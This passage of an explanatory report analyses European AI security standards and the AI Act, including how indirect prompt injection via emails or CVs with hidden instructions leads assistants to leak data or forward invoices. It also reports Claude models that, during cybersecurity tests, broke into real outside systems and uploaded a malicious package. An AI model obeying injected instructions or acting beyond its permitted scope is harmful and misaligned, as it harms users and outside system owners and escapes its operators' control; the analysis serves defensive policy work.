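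The standard's references contain little evidence that the 2021 reports influenced it directly. ETSI cited ENISA's 2023 framework under four of the principles, but cited neither ENISA's 2021 report nor its own survey of defences. The guide does refer to the 2024 version of that survey as material for training engineers.

The standard mentions the cost of implementing controls, but not that they can make a model less accurate, as ENISA had warned. A company that follows the standard may therefore be surprised by the loss of accuracy.

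### Should a standard name defences?

Defensive distillation is a good argument for leaving specific techniques out of a standard. A standards committee could reasonably have required it in 2016. After Carlini and Wagner broke it, companies would have had to keep using it until the committee revised the standard. ETSI took almost eight months to turn TS 104 223 into a European Standard, even though the text changed very little.

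A standard that covers every kind of AI system can't be very specific. The same 72 provisions apply to a shop's chatbot, a fraud detector and a company that trains large language models. STRIP would be of little use to the shop, and a limit on queries wouldn't protect a model that people run on their own computers.

Process requirements may also prevent more harm than techniques would, because most of the attacks in the industry survey that Polemi and Praça cited targeted ordinary infrastructure. Access controls, backups and a tested recovery plan help against such attacks.

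The main drawback is that two companies can make the same claim and offer very different protection. One bank might hire specialists to attack its chatbot for a month, while another spends an afternoon trying 20 well-known attacks, and both could say they had tested their chatbots. The assessment guidance in TS 104 216 is supposed to help with this.

The standard also lets operators choose controls according to their cost and "corporate risk tolerance". This works when the operator bears the losses. A bank that has to refund stolen money has a good reason to prevent theft, but less reason to prevent its chatbot from revealing a customer's debts, because most of that harm falls on the customer, who had no say in how much risk to accept.

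Written justifications are a weak safeguard too. In one example in ETSI's guide, a company finds a fraud detection model that raises fewer false alarms than any other but has no documentation, and its developer can't supply any. The company justifies adopting the model anyway by saying that fewer false alarms will help it sell its product. It then scans the model for malicious code, tests it against attacks, tries it on low-risk cases first and hires former members of the team that built it. A less careful company could write the same justification, do a brief risk assessment, add one modest control and also claim compliance.

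ETSI was right not to prescribe defences, but it could have required developers to report which attacks they tried and how often each succeeded. Developers could still have chosen any defence.

### Adoption

National standards bodies adopted ETSI's standard quickly. Slovenia published it on 6 January 2026, a few days after it became valid in Estonia. National bodies must adopt European Standards, so adoption does not show how many companies use this one. Nor does the 80% support in the British consultation, because respondents were judging a proposal.

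In Britain, the standard may reach companies through the code it was based on. DSIT promised to update the code to match ETSI's text, and in January 2026 techUK expected it to do so soon.

ETSI advised companies to ask their cloud and model providers for evidence that they comply with TS 104 223. If large banks and governments did this, suppliers would have a commercial reason to comply even if no law required it. ETSI told small organisations whose suppliers have no evidence of compliance to read the supplier's documentation, judge for themselves whether it meets the provisions and record their findings on a wiki page.

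## Does the guidance fit language models and AI agents?

ENISA's 2021 classification of algorithms lists GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, as a supervised method for classification. This is partly reasonable, because GPT-3 learned to write by predicting the next piece of text. Each step was a choice among about 50,000 possible pieces, and the training text supplied the right answer. But people use language models to write letters and programs, and increasingly as agents that take actions such as sending emails. ENISA defined text as a succession of characters, such as a tweet. A language model may follow instructions in the tweet instead of only labeling it, as a classifier would.

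ENISA could hardly have covered prompt injection in 2021. The programmer Simon Willison named the attack in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT was released. ETSI left prompt injection out of EN 304 223, which is much harder to excuse because it adopted the standard three years after ChatGPT's release.

### How prompt injection differs from evasion

In its guide to the standard, ETSI defined an evasion attack as one that manipulates input data to cause incorrect or unexpected outputs without altering the model. Read literally, this definition includes prompt injection. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) also treats prompt injection as evasion in its 2025 guide *Evasion Attacks on LLMs*, along with jailbreaks and adversarial examples. But most of the defences and tests that ENISA and ETSI collected for evasion don't work for prompt injection.

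An adversarial example is usually an ordinary picture with a small change, and adversarial training and randomised smoothing both depend on a limit to the size of that change. In the earlier example of the inbox assistant, the attacker instead writes a new email containing a malicious instruction, such as to forward the user's invoices to an outside address. The email can be one sentence or three pages long, so developers have no such limit to train against.

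The right answer is also harder to define for language models, because it can depend on who wrote the input. An X-ray shows a knife or doesn't regardless of who took it, but "Forward the invoices to this address" is a legitimate instruction if the user wrote it and an attack if a stranger did. The words are the same in both cases, so a filter that looks only at them can't tell the difference.

The underlying problem is that a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads in a single stream of text. Prepared statements keep commands apart from data in a database query, and language models have no reliable equivalent. A developer can put markers around each email and tell the model to ignore any instructions between them, but the model may still follow those instructions.

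### Prompts in the standard

ETSI's EN 304 223 defines three terms that matter mainly for generative AI. A prompt is an input that directs or guides a model's response and can include questions, instructions or context. A system prompt is a predefined set of instructions, such as "answer only questions about this bank's products". Guardrails are predefined constraints that limit a system's outputs and behaviour.

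ETSI named indirect prompt injection only in the introduction and not in any of the 72 provisions, though several of them could apply to it. The definition of a prompt comes close to describing the weakness this attack exploits, because it puts instructions and context in the same input.

| Provision | Force | What it covers | Limit for prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1.2-2 | Shall | Withstanding adversarial attacks | Gives no method or measure of success |
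| 5.1.2-3 | Shall | An audit trail that includes prompts | Helps mainly after an attack |
| 5.1.2-6 | Shall | Only necessary permissions on other systems | A useful assistant may need dangerous permissions |
| 5.1.3-1 | Should | Attacks specific to AI in threat modelling | Names poisoning, model inversion and membership inference as examples |
| 5.2.1-4.1 | Shall | Checking and sanitising data and inputs | A malicious instruction can look like ordinary text |
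| 5.2.4-3 | Should | A log of changes to system prompts | The attacker doesn't need to change the system prompt |
| 5.2.5-4.1 | Should | Testing whether outputs give operators or end-users unintended influence | The attacker may be neither |

Provision 5.1.3-1 introduces its three examples with "such as", so a careful analyst would add prompt injection, the main threat to a chatbot. But an analyst could also copy only the three examples into a template and miss it.

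Provision 5.2.5-4.1 comes closest to describing prompt injection, because making an assistant forward invoices is certainly unintended influence. However, ETSI limited the provision to influence by operators and end-users, which covers direct prompt injection, where the user types the attack. Indirect prompt injection may fall outside it, because the user is usually the victim and the stranger who sent the email may never have used the assistant.

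The standard defines guardrails but mentions them in only one provision, which recommends that developers document them. A company without guardrails could follow that recommendation by stating that it has none.

In January 2026, a notice carried by Wired-Gov, a British site for public-sector news, listed indirect prompt injection among the high-risk threats that the standard tackles. This somewhat overstates the standard's coverage, because its general duties can reduce the damage but readers have to work out which ones apply.

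### Examples in the guide

ETSI's guide, TR 104 128, fills much of this gap. It defines prompt injection and lists it among the most common threats. In one example, a company's threat model for a chatbot that summarises documents shows that someone could hide instructions in an uploaded PDF. The company tests the chatbot for this before release and adds the attack to its annual penetration test, in which specialists try to break in. If the developer can't remove the weakness, it tells the operator, who can check PDFs.

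ETSI also showed that the risk of indirect prompt injection depends on how a chatbot is used, rating it high for recruitment and low for summarising internal documents. A job applicant has a motive to hide "recommend this candidate" in a CV, perhaps in white text on a white page. The low rating is less convincing, because internal documents often contain text from outside the company, such as customers' complaints and suppliers' contracts.

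The guide's advice on defences is limited. It mentions input validation, careful prompt design and guardrails that detect attacks, but gives no evidence of how well they work. Suppose a filter catches 99% of malicious emails, and an attacker sends 500 with different wording. If the filter's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one email gets through is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%. Published defences against prompt injection have also done badly against attackers who adapt to them, so a developer can't assume the filter will keep catching 99%.

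For testing, the guide refers readers to TR 104 066, whose 20 attack techniques are all ways to make adversarial examples. Someone testing a chatbot's security will get more help from the guide's other references, such as the list of ten major risks for language model applications from OWASP, a software security non-profit.

The guide is more useful than the standard here, but it is optional, so a company can claim to comply with EN 304 223 without reading the guide.

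### Permissions for agents

An injected instruction may lead a chatbot to give a bad answer, but it may lead an agent to take an action, such as sending invoices. ETSI's guide defines agentic systems as AI systems that can start and carry out actions autonomously, and warns that an attacker can coerce them. It discusses them under provision 5.1.2-6, the rule on permissions.

This requirement is probably the most valuable one for agents because it works even when the attacker has fooled the model. An assistant that can't send email can't forward the invoices that way, whatever it has read. ETSI suggested listing every connection and permission and asking a security specialist what harm the system could do with them. It also told developers to consider what would happen if the agent used its connections in the wrong order.

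The order matters because permissions that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. In 2025, Willison pointed out that an agent is vulnerable to data theft if it can read private data, read text from strangers and communicate externally. Removing any one of the three blocks the theft. But an email assistant that answers messages needs all three, so the company could grant them all and still comply with the provision.

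The company then has to limit how the assistant uses its permissions. It could let the assistant write only to people the user has already emailed, or ask the user to approve each message. ETSI's guide distinguishes between an override, which lets staff cancel an action, and manual release, which makes the system wait for approval. In its example, an override is enough for booking appointments, but a person has to approve personalised offers to customers. Nobody can cancel an email that has already reached a thief, so the assistant would need manual release.

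People who see 50 approval requests a day may stop reading them. The guide tells developers not to condition people to click an approve button. The standard only recommends designing for human oversight, but a company that relies on oversight to control a risk must build and maintain technical measures to support that oversight.

Standards bodies were still working on security for AI agents in 2026. At ETSI's security conference that October, Cadzow, who chairs the AI security committee, gave a talk that ETSI listed as "EN 304 223 — setting the baseline for addressing agentic AI". "Baseline" is a fair description, since the standard has no provisions specifically for agents. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, has a more specific project called *Security framework and technical requirements for autonomous AI agents*. The ITU lists ETSI's committee among the groups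 it will consult and has scheduled the work for the last quarter of 2028.

National agencies can move faster. In August 2026, the NCSC urged organisations to use sandboxing (isolated environments that limit what a program can reach), human oversight and tight access controls for agents (Mascellino, 2026, *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*). EN 304 223 requires separate environments for developing and tuning models but has no equivalent requirement for agents in use.

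### ETSI's report on generative AI

When ETSI announced EN 304 223 in January 2026, it promised a report, TR 104 159, that would apply the standard's principles to generative AI and provide "more prescriptive specifications" where necessary. It published the report, *Understanding and Preventing Harm from Generative AI* (2026), the same month. As a Technical Report, it can't contain requirements, and it is organised by type of harm instead of by the standard's 13 principles.

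Most of the report is about harmful content and how to find or remove it. It summarises laws and voluntary codes from nine countries and the EU, then covers copyright, misinformation, leaks of confidential data, malicious code, spam and deepfakes. Prompt injection takes up about a page.

That page explains the indirect attack well. ETSI pointed out that an attacker doesn't need access to the AI system, only to something it reads, such as an email, a saved document or a web page. The attacker's instructions can be invisible to the user, because an assistant reads text differently from a person. The attack can let the attacker steal data, carry out phishing or run code.

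In one sentence, ETSI listed good data hygiene, evaluation before deployment, user training and technical guardrails as countermeasures. It didn't explain how to use any of them against this attack. User training is an odd choice for instructions that users can't see, though it could teach people not to use an assistant on documents from strangers.

The report's chapter on deepfakes has better evidence about filters. Microsoft's image generator had a filter to stop people from making pictures of public figures, but users got around it by misspelling Taylor Swift's name. A filter for malicious instructions has the same weakness, and there are far more ways to rephrase an instruction than to misspell a name.

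ETSI dealt with agents in a definition and a note. The note says that the threats and mitigations for generative AI are also relevant to agentic AI, because the second evolved from the first. This is true of prompt injection, but less true of measures such as labelling AI-generated content or asking users to check facts, which assume that a person will see the output before it has any effect. The definition describes agentic AI as "small, specialized pieces of software", which hardly fits an agent built on a large general-purpose model. An ETSI guide from eight months earlier had a better definition.

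### German and French advice

BSI warned early, in July 2023, that indirect prompt injection was an intrinsic weakness of language models built into other applications. EN 304 223 cites a different BSI publication from that year, *AI Security Concerns in a Nutshell*, which deals mainly with evasion, poisoning and the extraction of information from models.

*Security recommendations for a generative AI system*, from France's national cybersecurity agency ANSSI, covers only the architecture around a language model. It leaves out data quality and model performance and refers readers to other bodies, including ENISA, BSI and the American standards institute NIST. This focus on architecture suits prompt injection, because no known training method reliably prevents it.

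ANSSI advised organisations not to let AI systems take critical actions on their computer systems automatically. It also advised them to limit automatic actions by any AI system that processes input they don't control. The second recommendation is more precise than ETSI's rule on permissions because it takes into account what the system has read. An email assistant could work like this:

1. The user asks for a summary of today's messages, and the assistant starts with permission to read and send email.
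2. It opens a message from a stranger.
3. Ordinary software, which the message can't persuade, withdraws the assistant's permission to send anything without approval.
4. If the message contains an instruction to forward the invoices, the assistant may try to obey, but the user sees the request and can refuse.

The cost is that the assistant becomes less useful whenever it reads something from outside, which for email is most of the time.

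The two agencies took a similar approach in their joint *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* (2025). Under zero trust, no part of a system is trusted automatically, so the software around a language model checks the model's requests as it would check requests from an unknown source. The principles include sandboxing, restrictions on inputs and outputs, and monitoring.

ETSI's standard cites neither this document nor ANSSI's recommendations, but they are indirectly connected. ANSSI co-signed the NCSC's November 2023 guidelines on AI security, and the British code behind the standard grew out of those guidelines.

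### AI as target and attacker

Since 2019, ETSI has worked on countering attacks that use AI as well as on protecting AI. *TC SAI*, the web page of ETSI's AI security committee, describes countering these attacks as the area "where AI is the 'problem'". In a flyer, ETSI (2026) called this area "Mitigating Malicious AI" and described AI as the attack vector, or means of attack.

Separate documents mostly cover the protection of AI systems and the misuse of AI. EN 304 223 focuses on protecting AI systems, and provision 5.1.3-1 requires companies to manage security risks "to their systems". Its guide excludes misuse of AI but notes that controls such as monitoring and query limits can also make misuse harder. The report on generative AI covers misuse, but mainly by people who use AI to write malware or fraudulent emails.

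ENISA's recent threat reporting has also concentrated on criminals who use AI. Its *Threat Landscape 2025* analysed nearly 4,900 incidents from July 2024 to June 2025. According to the report, AI-supported phishing reportedly made up more than 80% of the social engineering (tricking people instead of breaking into machines) observed worldwide by early 2025. The figure shows that AI had become a routine tool for fraud, but not that it made the fraud more successful. ENISA's 2026 recommendations to national authorities continue this focus on attackers, addressing threats that move at machine speed.

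Prompt injection doesn't fit neatly into either area. The attacker first targets the assistant and then uses it against its owner or other people. If the assistant emails the same malicious instruction to everyone in the user's address book, and some of those people use similar assistants, the attack can spread like a computer worm. A company that assesses only the risk to its own system would overlook most of the victims.

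ETSI's TS 104 050 comes closer to covering attacks by AI agents, because it requires analysts to consider AI as a possible threat agent as well as a weakness. EN 304 223 doesn't cite TS 104 050, so a company can comply with EN 304 223 without considering whether its own agent could attack anyone.

### When nobody hijacks the agent

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described a harder case in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). In four incidents, Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their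 tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

ETSI's report on generative AI, published that January, stated that current systems couldn't create working malware on their own. Its discussion of malicious code relied on sources from 2024 and 2025, and the incidents show how quickly such judgements can go out of date.

The incidents also don't match the standard's definition of an adversarial attack, because nobody was trying to manipulate these models. The nearest term is "excessive agency", which appears in the guide but not in the standard. The guide defines it as an AI system's ability to act beyond its intended scope.

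The most relevant requirement, Provision 5.2.2-3, requires developers to create dedicated environments for development and tuning, with technical controls that keep them separate. If a security test counts as development, a properly separated environment would have kept the models off the internet. But ETSI justified the separation mainly as a way to protect training data. A company with that purpose might focus on keeping intruders out and check less carefully whether the model can reach systems outside its environment.

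The rule on permissions helps less, because it governs the access that a company grants to its AI system, and nobody had granted Claude access to the outside systems. The guide's suggested question for a security specialist is about harm to the organisation itself, but the victims here were outsiders.

The standard requires developers and operators to have a tested plan for managing incidents, but only recommends that they help end-users and "affected entities" after one. ETSI's definition of affected entities is faulty and, read literally, would leave out the owners of the systems that Claude broke into.

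## How did resistance to attack become a duty under EU law?

In 2019, a group of experts advised that AI systems should be able to resist attacks. The European Commission proposed a binding rule in 2021, and the EU adopted it in 2024 as part of Article 15 of the AI Act. The rule covers only high-risk AI systems, and under an amendment made in July 2026, nobody has to comply with it before December 2027.

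### From ethics guidelines to Article 15

The Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in April 2019. One of the group's seven requirements was technical robustness and safety, which included resilience to attack. The group warned that attackers might target a system's data, model, or underlying hardware and software, and gave data poisoning as an example. Companies could ignore the guidelines without penalty. In *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*, Smuha contrasted the ethics guidelines that regulators around the world were issuing with the binding rules that the EU chose.

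In its White Paper of February 2020, the Commission suggested that the law should require high-risk AI to withstand both open attacks and subtler attempts to manipulate data or algorithms. It proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and Article 15 of that proposal named two kinds of attack, data poisoning and adversarial examples.

The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then amended the proposal and negotiated a common text. The table compares the Commission's version of Article 15 with the final one.

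| Subject | Proposal, 2021 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors and faults | Systems must be resilient | Systems must be "as resilient as possible" |
| Feedback loops | Developers must address biased outputs | Developers must also eliminate the risk or reduce it as far as possible |
| What attackers must not alter | Use or performance | Use, outputs or performance |
| Purpose of security measures | Prevent and control for attacks | Prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks |
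| Named weaknesses | Data poisoning, adversarial examples, model flaws | The same, plus model poisoning and confidentiality attacks |
| Measurement | No provision | The Commission encourages benchmarks |

The European Parliament (2024) added references to both new attacks in the amendments it adopted on 14 June 2023, along with the longer list of what security measures should do. The Council's position of December 2022 had kept the Commission's shorter list. Digital Watch's *EU AI Act* shows the institutions' versions side by side.

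In the Act, model poisoning means tampering with "pre-trained components used in training". Suppose a company builds a program to rank job applicants, starting with a language model it found online. If someone has planted a backdoor in that model, the program will be unsafe even if the company's own training data is clean. The 2021 text mentioned poisoning of the training data but not of pre-trained components, although a court might have treated the backdoor as a model flaw.

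Adding confidentiality attacks filled a larger gap. The 2021 proposal required resilience against attempts to alter a system's use or performance. Someone who uses membership inference to find out whose CVs were in the training data alters neither, so the proposal arguably didn't cover privacy attacks. The final Act doesn't define confidentiality attacks, but AI Act Explorer's *Recital 76* gives membership inference as an example of an attack on a trained model. Recitals explain the purpose of an EU law and help courts interpret it, but they don't create duties.

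The new paragraph on measurement can also be traced to Parliament. Eva Maydell, who drafted the industry committee's opinion on the Act, complained that Europe had no relevant metrics to guide developers. The European Parliament's *Draft Opinion of the Committee on Industry, Research and Energy* (2022) therefore called for a common European authority on benchmarking. Standards bodies would decide what the standard should be, and the new authority would work out how to meet and measure it. The European Parliament's *Opinion of the Committee on Industry, Research and Energy* (2022) kept this proposal that June. The final Act makes a much weaker commitment. It creates no such authority and tells the Commission to "encourage, as appropriate," the development of benchmarks and ways of measuring accuracy and robustness.

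### Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

Article 15 of the AI Act requires a high-risk system to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in all three throughout its life. A program that ranks job applicants, for example, is high-risk because the Act lists recruitment among its high-risk uses.

The company has to state the program's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. The Act sets no minimum accuracy. The choice of metric matters because a program that rejects all 1,000 applicants is 95% accurate if only 50 of them are suitable.

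The Act uses the word **robustness** more narrowly than most machine learning researchers do. It covers errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, such as a CV with missing dates or a badly scanned page. The company must take technical and organisational measures against them. These can include backups and fail-safe plans, such as sending a person any CV that the program can't read properly.

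The rules on robustness also cover feedback loops in systems that keep learning after release. If the program slightly overrates graduates of one university, employers who trust the ranking will hire more of them. If the program then learns from those decisions, the extra hires will reinforce the error. The company has to design the program to make this as unlikely as possible, and correct for it if it happens anyway.

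**Cybersecurity** covers deliberate attacks. The system has to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. The company's defences must suit the circumstances and the risks, and where appropriate must include measures against the attacks in the table.

Researchers call a model's resistance to adversarial examples "adversarial robustness", but the Act treats it as cybersecurity. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a legal study, concluded that both requirements call for resilience against disruptions to performance but differ in the cause of the disruption. The distinction matters in practice because a company can meet the cybersecurity requirement, but not the robustness requirement, by complying with another EU law.

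The Act doesn't mention prompt injection, but its general wording fits the attack fairly well and is clearer on this point than EN 304 223. An applicant who hides "recommend this candidate" in white text is an unauthorised third party trying to alter the program's output. The hidden text is also an input designed to cause the model to make a mistake.

It is less clear whether Article 15 covers insiders, such as the malicious radiologist who mislabels X-rays in ENISA's imaginary clinic. A radiologist who works for the clinic is arguably not a third party and certainly has permission to label images. But Article 15 lists data poisoning among the attacks without specifying who carries it out, so a careful provider would plan for insiders too.

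### What counts as appropriate?

Article 15 requires an "appropriate level" of cybersecurity, so some systems need more protection than others. A program that ranks applicants for thousands of employers needs more than one that a single firm uses for a few jobs a year. The article also requires particular kinds of measures only "where appropriate", so a provider may not need all of them. For example, the Act covers some AI systems that follow rules written by experts, and those with no training data don't need measures against data poisoning.

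Neither phrase is defined numerically. Attackers can fool even the best defended image classifiers some of the time, and the article sets no maximum success rate for attacks on a high-risk system. Under Article 8, providers must consider the system's purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. The draft standard that should supply the technical detail, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, reached its enquiry stage only in May 2026.

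For most of the uses listed in the Act, including recruitment, the company that makes the system also carries out the conformity assessment. A national authority can disagree later, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the article means. As with "corporate risk tolerance" in EN 304 223, the company is judging a risk that falls largely on other people, who in recruitment are the rejected applicants.

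### The Joint Research Centre's reading

The most detailed official interpretation is *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act* (2023), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It analysed the proposal rather than the final text, but its main points still apply because the final article also addresses "high-risk AI systems".

According to the Centre, the cybersecurity requirement applies to the system as a whole, not directly to components such as the model. A provider should assess the security risks of the whole design and reduce them through a continuous process that combines proven security practice with controls specific to AI. A system can therefore comply even if its model is easy to fool, as long as other measures deal with the risk.

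The recruitment company could use this approach against hidden text. Ordinary software would turn each CV into a picture and pass only the visible words to the model. The model would be just as likely to follow a planted instruction, but it would never receive white text on a white page. An applicant could still put an instruction in small visible print, so the company might also have a person check the highest-ranked CVs.

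Finally, the Centre acknowledged that current techniques for securing models have limits and that other measures can't always make up for them. It concluded that compliance "may not be feasible" for some high-risk systems that use emerging AI technologies. Providers can't legally sell a non-compliant system in the EU for a high-risk use.

The wording of Article 15 favours the Centre. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, which allows for technical limits, but simply "resilient" to attacks. If lawmakers had wanted the same allowance for attacks, they could have repeated the phrase in the next paragraph. A provider might still object that an "appropriate" level of security can't be more than anyone knows how to achieve. Article 8 gives this argument some support, since it requires providers to take the state of the art into account.

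The Centre's report doesn't bind courts or national authorities. The Commission must also publish guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15. These guidelines will probably carry more weight with authorities, but they won't bind courts either.

### Which systems are covered, and from when?

Article 15 was due to apply from 2 August 2026 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, moved that date to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment under the laws in Annex I, it moved the date from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original August 2026 deadline.

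Many of the systems that ENISA and ETSI used to explain attacks fall outside Article 15 or come under it only indirectly.

| System | Does Article 15 apply? | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Program that ranks job applicants | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Model that scores people's creditworthiness | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Diagnostic model sold as a medical device that needs outside assessment | Yes | 2 August 2028 |
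| Safety component in a factory machine | Through new rules under the machinery law | By 2 August 2028 |
| Car system that reads road signs | Only through vehicle law | None in the AI Act |
| Airport system that finds knives in bags | Only through aviation security law | None in the AI Act |
| Bank model that detects payment fraud | Normally no | None |
| Bank chatbot that answers questions about fees | Normally no | None |

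Section B of the AI Act's Annex I lists products that have their own detailed approval systems, such as cars and airport security equipment. When the Commission writes technical rules for these products under other laws, it has to take the AI Act's requirements into account. The 2026 amendment moved machinery into the same section. Vehicle regulators therefore have more responsibility than Article 15's enforcers for dealing with the standard example of an adversarial attack, a stop sign altered with stickers.

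Fraud detection is also outside this article, because the Act lists credit scoring as high-risk but exempts systems that detect financial fraud. The exemption may be sensible, since banks already lose money when fraudsters get past their models, but it means the article would usually not cover the poisoned fraud detector from ENISA's scheme.

The amendment could also narrow the duty for products such as medical devices. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where it will limit requirements in Articles 9 to 15 because another product law already provides equivalent or better protection. It may limit them only if the overall level of protection stays the same.

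A company that put at least one unit of a system on the market before the relevant date can also keep selling the same type and model without complying, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A recruitment program released in November 2027 could stay on sale for years without any duty under Article 15 to resist attacks. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. The exemption saves manufacturers from redesigning finished products, but it is bad for security because an unchanged model becomes easier to attack as researchers publish new methods.

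### Credit for other security work

The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law of 2024, sets security requirements for "products with digital elements", which include most software and connected devices sold in the EU. Manufacturers must assess risks, release products without known exploitable vulnerabilities and fix problems that emerge later. The Act's main obligations are due to apply from 11 December 2027, nine days after Article 15 starts to apply to recruitment software.

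A provider covered by both laws can use its work under the Cyber Resilience Act to satisfy the cybersecurity part of Article 15. It has to meet three conditions:

1. The product meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential security requirements.
2. The manufacturer's processes for handling vulnerabilities meet that law's requirements too.
3. The declaration of conformity, in which the manufacturer formally states that the product complies, demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 requires.

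The third condition means the recruitment company still has to deal with attacks on the model. Without it, the company might encrypt its files, issue regular updates and claim to comply with Article 15 without ever considering poisoned training data. The arrangement mainly saves the company from proving the same thing twice.

The rule was already in the Cyber Resilience Act. In 2026 the European Union repeated it in a new paragraph of Article 42 of the AI Act to make it more visible, and stated that the relationship between the two laws should not change. The rule doesn't cover accuracy or robustness, so the company still has to show separately that its program can handle badly scanned CVs.

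Medical devices are outside the Cyber Resilience Act, so the maker of a diagnostic model can't use this route. A bank that builds a credit scoring model purely for its own use can't either, because it isn't selling a product.

The two laws can also require different assessments. A product covered by both normally follows the AI Act's procedure. But if the Cyber Resilience Act classes the product as "important" or "critical", the company can't always rely on the self-assessment that the AI Act allows. According to Recital 78, the Cyber Resilience Act's procedure then applies to that act's essential security requirements, while the AI Act's self-assessment still covers everything else.

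Under Article 42, authorities must also presume that a system with a certificate from a recognised EU cybersecurity scheme meets the cybersecurity requirements, but only as far as the certificate covers them. The EU adopted the first such scheme, EUCC, in 2024. It uses the Common Criteria, an international method for evaluating the security of products such as smart cards. A certificate for the chip that runs a model might help show that an intruder can't read the model's parameters, but it would not cover adversarial examples.

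### Separate duties for the largest models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

Article 55 requires the developers of these models to evaluate them, including through documented adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. Developers must also report serious incidents and ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure.

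Adversarial testing under Article 55 has a different purpose from the tests that ETSI described for image classifiers. A tester might try to get a model to help build a biological weapon, to see whether its safeguards hold. The cybersecurity duty is largely meant to prevent theft of the model, because thieves could remove those safeguards. Unlike Article 15, Article 55 does not list attacks or separately require accuracy or robustness.

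If the recruitment company builds its program on one of these models, each article applies to a different company. The model's developer has to protect the model's parameters and test it for systemic risks. The recruitment company has to protect its program from instructions hidden in applicants' CVs, which even perfect security at the developer's data centre wouldn't stop. The Act requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the recruitment company needs to comply.

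The Commission published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025 to help developers meet these duties. Under its safety and security chapter, developers decide which attackers they need to keep out, including outside criminals and their own staff, and choose protection to match. They also have to make their safeguards robust to jailbreaking and to attackers who retrain the model. The security commitments don't apply to a model less capable than one whose parameters anyone can already download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it.

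Most of the leading American developers signed the code in 2025, but Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signing has less legal effect than following a harmonised standard. The European Union noted in the 2026 amendment that such codes don't provide a presumption of conformity, although developers can rely on an adequate code to show how they comply.

These duties began in August 2025, more than two years before Article 15 will apply to anyone. The Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. According to Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*, Lucilla Sioli, director of the Commission's AI Office, told MEPs that the Commission would be able to request information, examine models and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. In extreme cases, it could restrict a model's availability in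 the EU.

Another Commission official, Despina Spanou, told the same members that the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act together would ensure a high level of security, but accepted that there might be gaps. In July, the Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) described the EU's security laws as a solid framework "if implemented effectively". But that same month, the EU postponed the part of the framework that deals with attacks on high-risk systems.

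### Did ENISA and ETSI influence the law?

ENISA's threat report appeared in December 2020, four months before the Commission proposed the AI Act. Both deal with poisoning and adversarial examples, but the documented links between them are too limited to show that one led to the other.

| Evidence | What it shows |
|---|---|
| The Joint Research Centre and two Commission departments were observers in ENISA's working group in 2020 | Commission staff had contact with ENISA's experts before the proposal |
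| Recital 78 tells the Commission to cooperate with ENISA on the cybersecurity of AI | ENISA has a role in applying the Act |
| Article 67 gives ENISA and ETSI permanent seats on the Act's advisory forum | Both can advise on how the Act works in practice |
| ENISA's 2023 report on standards thanks the Joint Research Centre and the Commission for their "active contribution" | The Commission helped ENISA to interpret the proposal |

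The final Act cites none of these ENISA and ETSI reports, and the evidence here doesn't show that anyone drafted Article 15 from them. In 2023, Parliament proposed amending Article 15 to involve ENISA in dealing with new cybersecurity problems across the EU's internal market. The final Act instead mentions ENISA's cooperation with the Commission in a recital, which creates no duty.

Some of the documented influence ran from the Commission to ENISA. ENISA set up its working group after the Commission's White Paper and took seven of its thirteen security properties from the Commission's expert group. The Commission describes ENISA's study of standards as work done in anticipation of the Act's requirements. ETSI also probably borrowed a phrase from Article 15 for its 2024 survey of defences.

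ENISA and ETSI are also linked in ways that have little to do with the law. ENISA credits its 2023 report on standards to three people, including S. Cadzow, who later chaired ETSI's AI security committee. Because the two organisations shared an expert, they are less likely to have reached similar advice independently.

Similar wording is poor evidence of influence because everyone was using terms from the same research. Academics had studied poisoning and adversarial examples for years before any of these bodies wrote about them. The Act describes adversarial examples as inputs designed to cause the model to make a mistake. OpenAI researchers had used nearly the same words in a 2017 blog post, before ETSI's AI security group existed.

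The Commission also had sources of its own. Its expert group mentioned data poisoning in 2019 and asked developers, in a July 2020 checklist, to consider data poisoning, "model evasion" and model inversion. The Joint Research Centre had published a report on the robustness of AI early in 2020. All of these came out before ENISA's threat report. The Commission could have written the attack list in its 2021 proposal without reading anything by ENISA or ETSI, although its staff probably did read some of their work.

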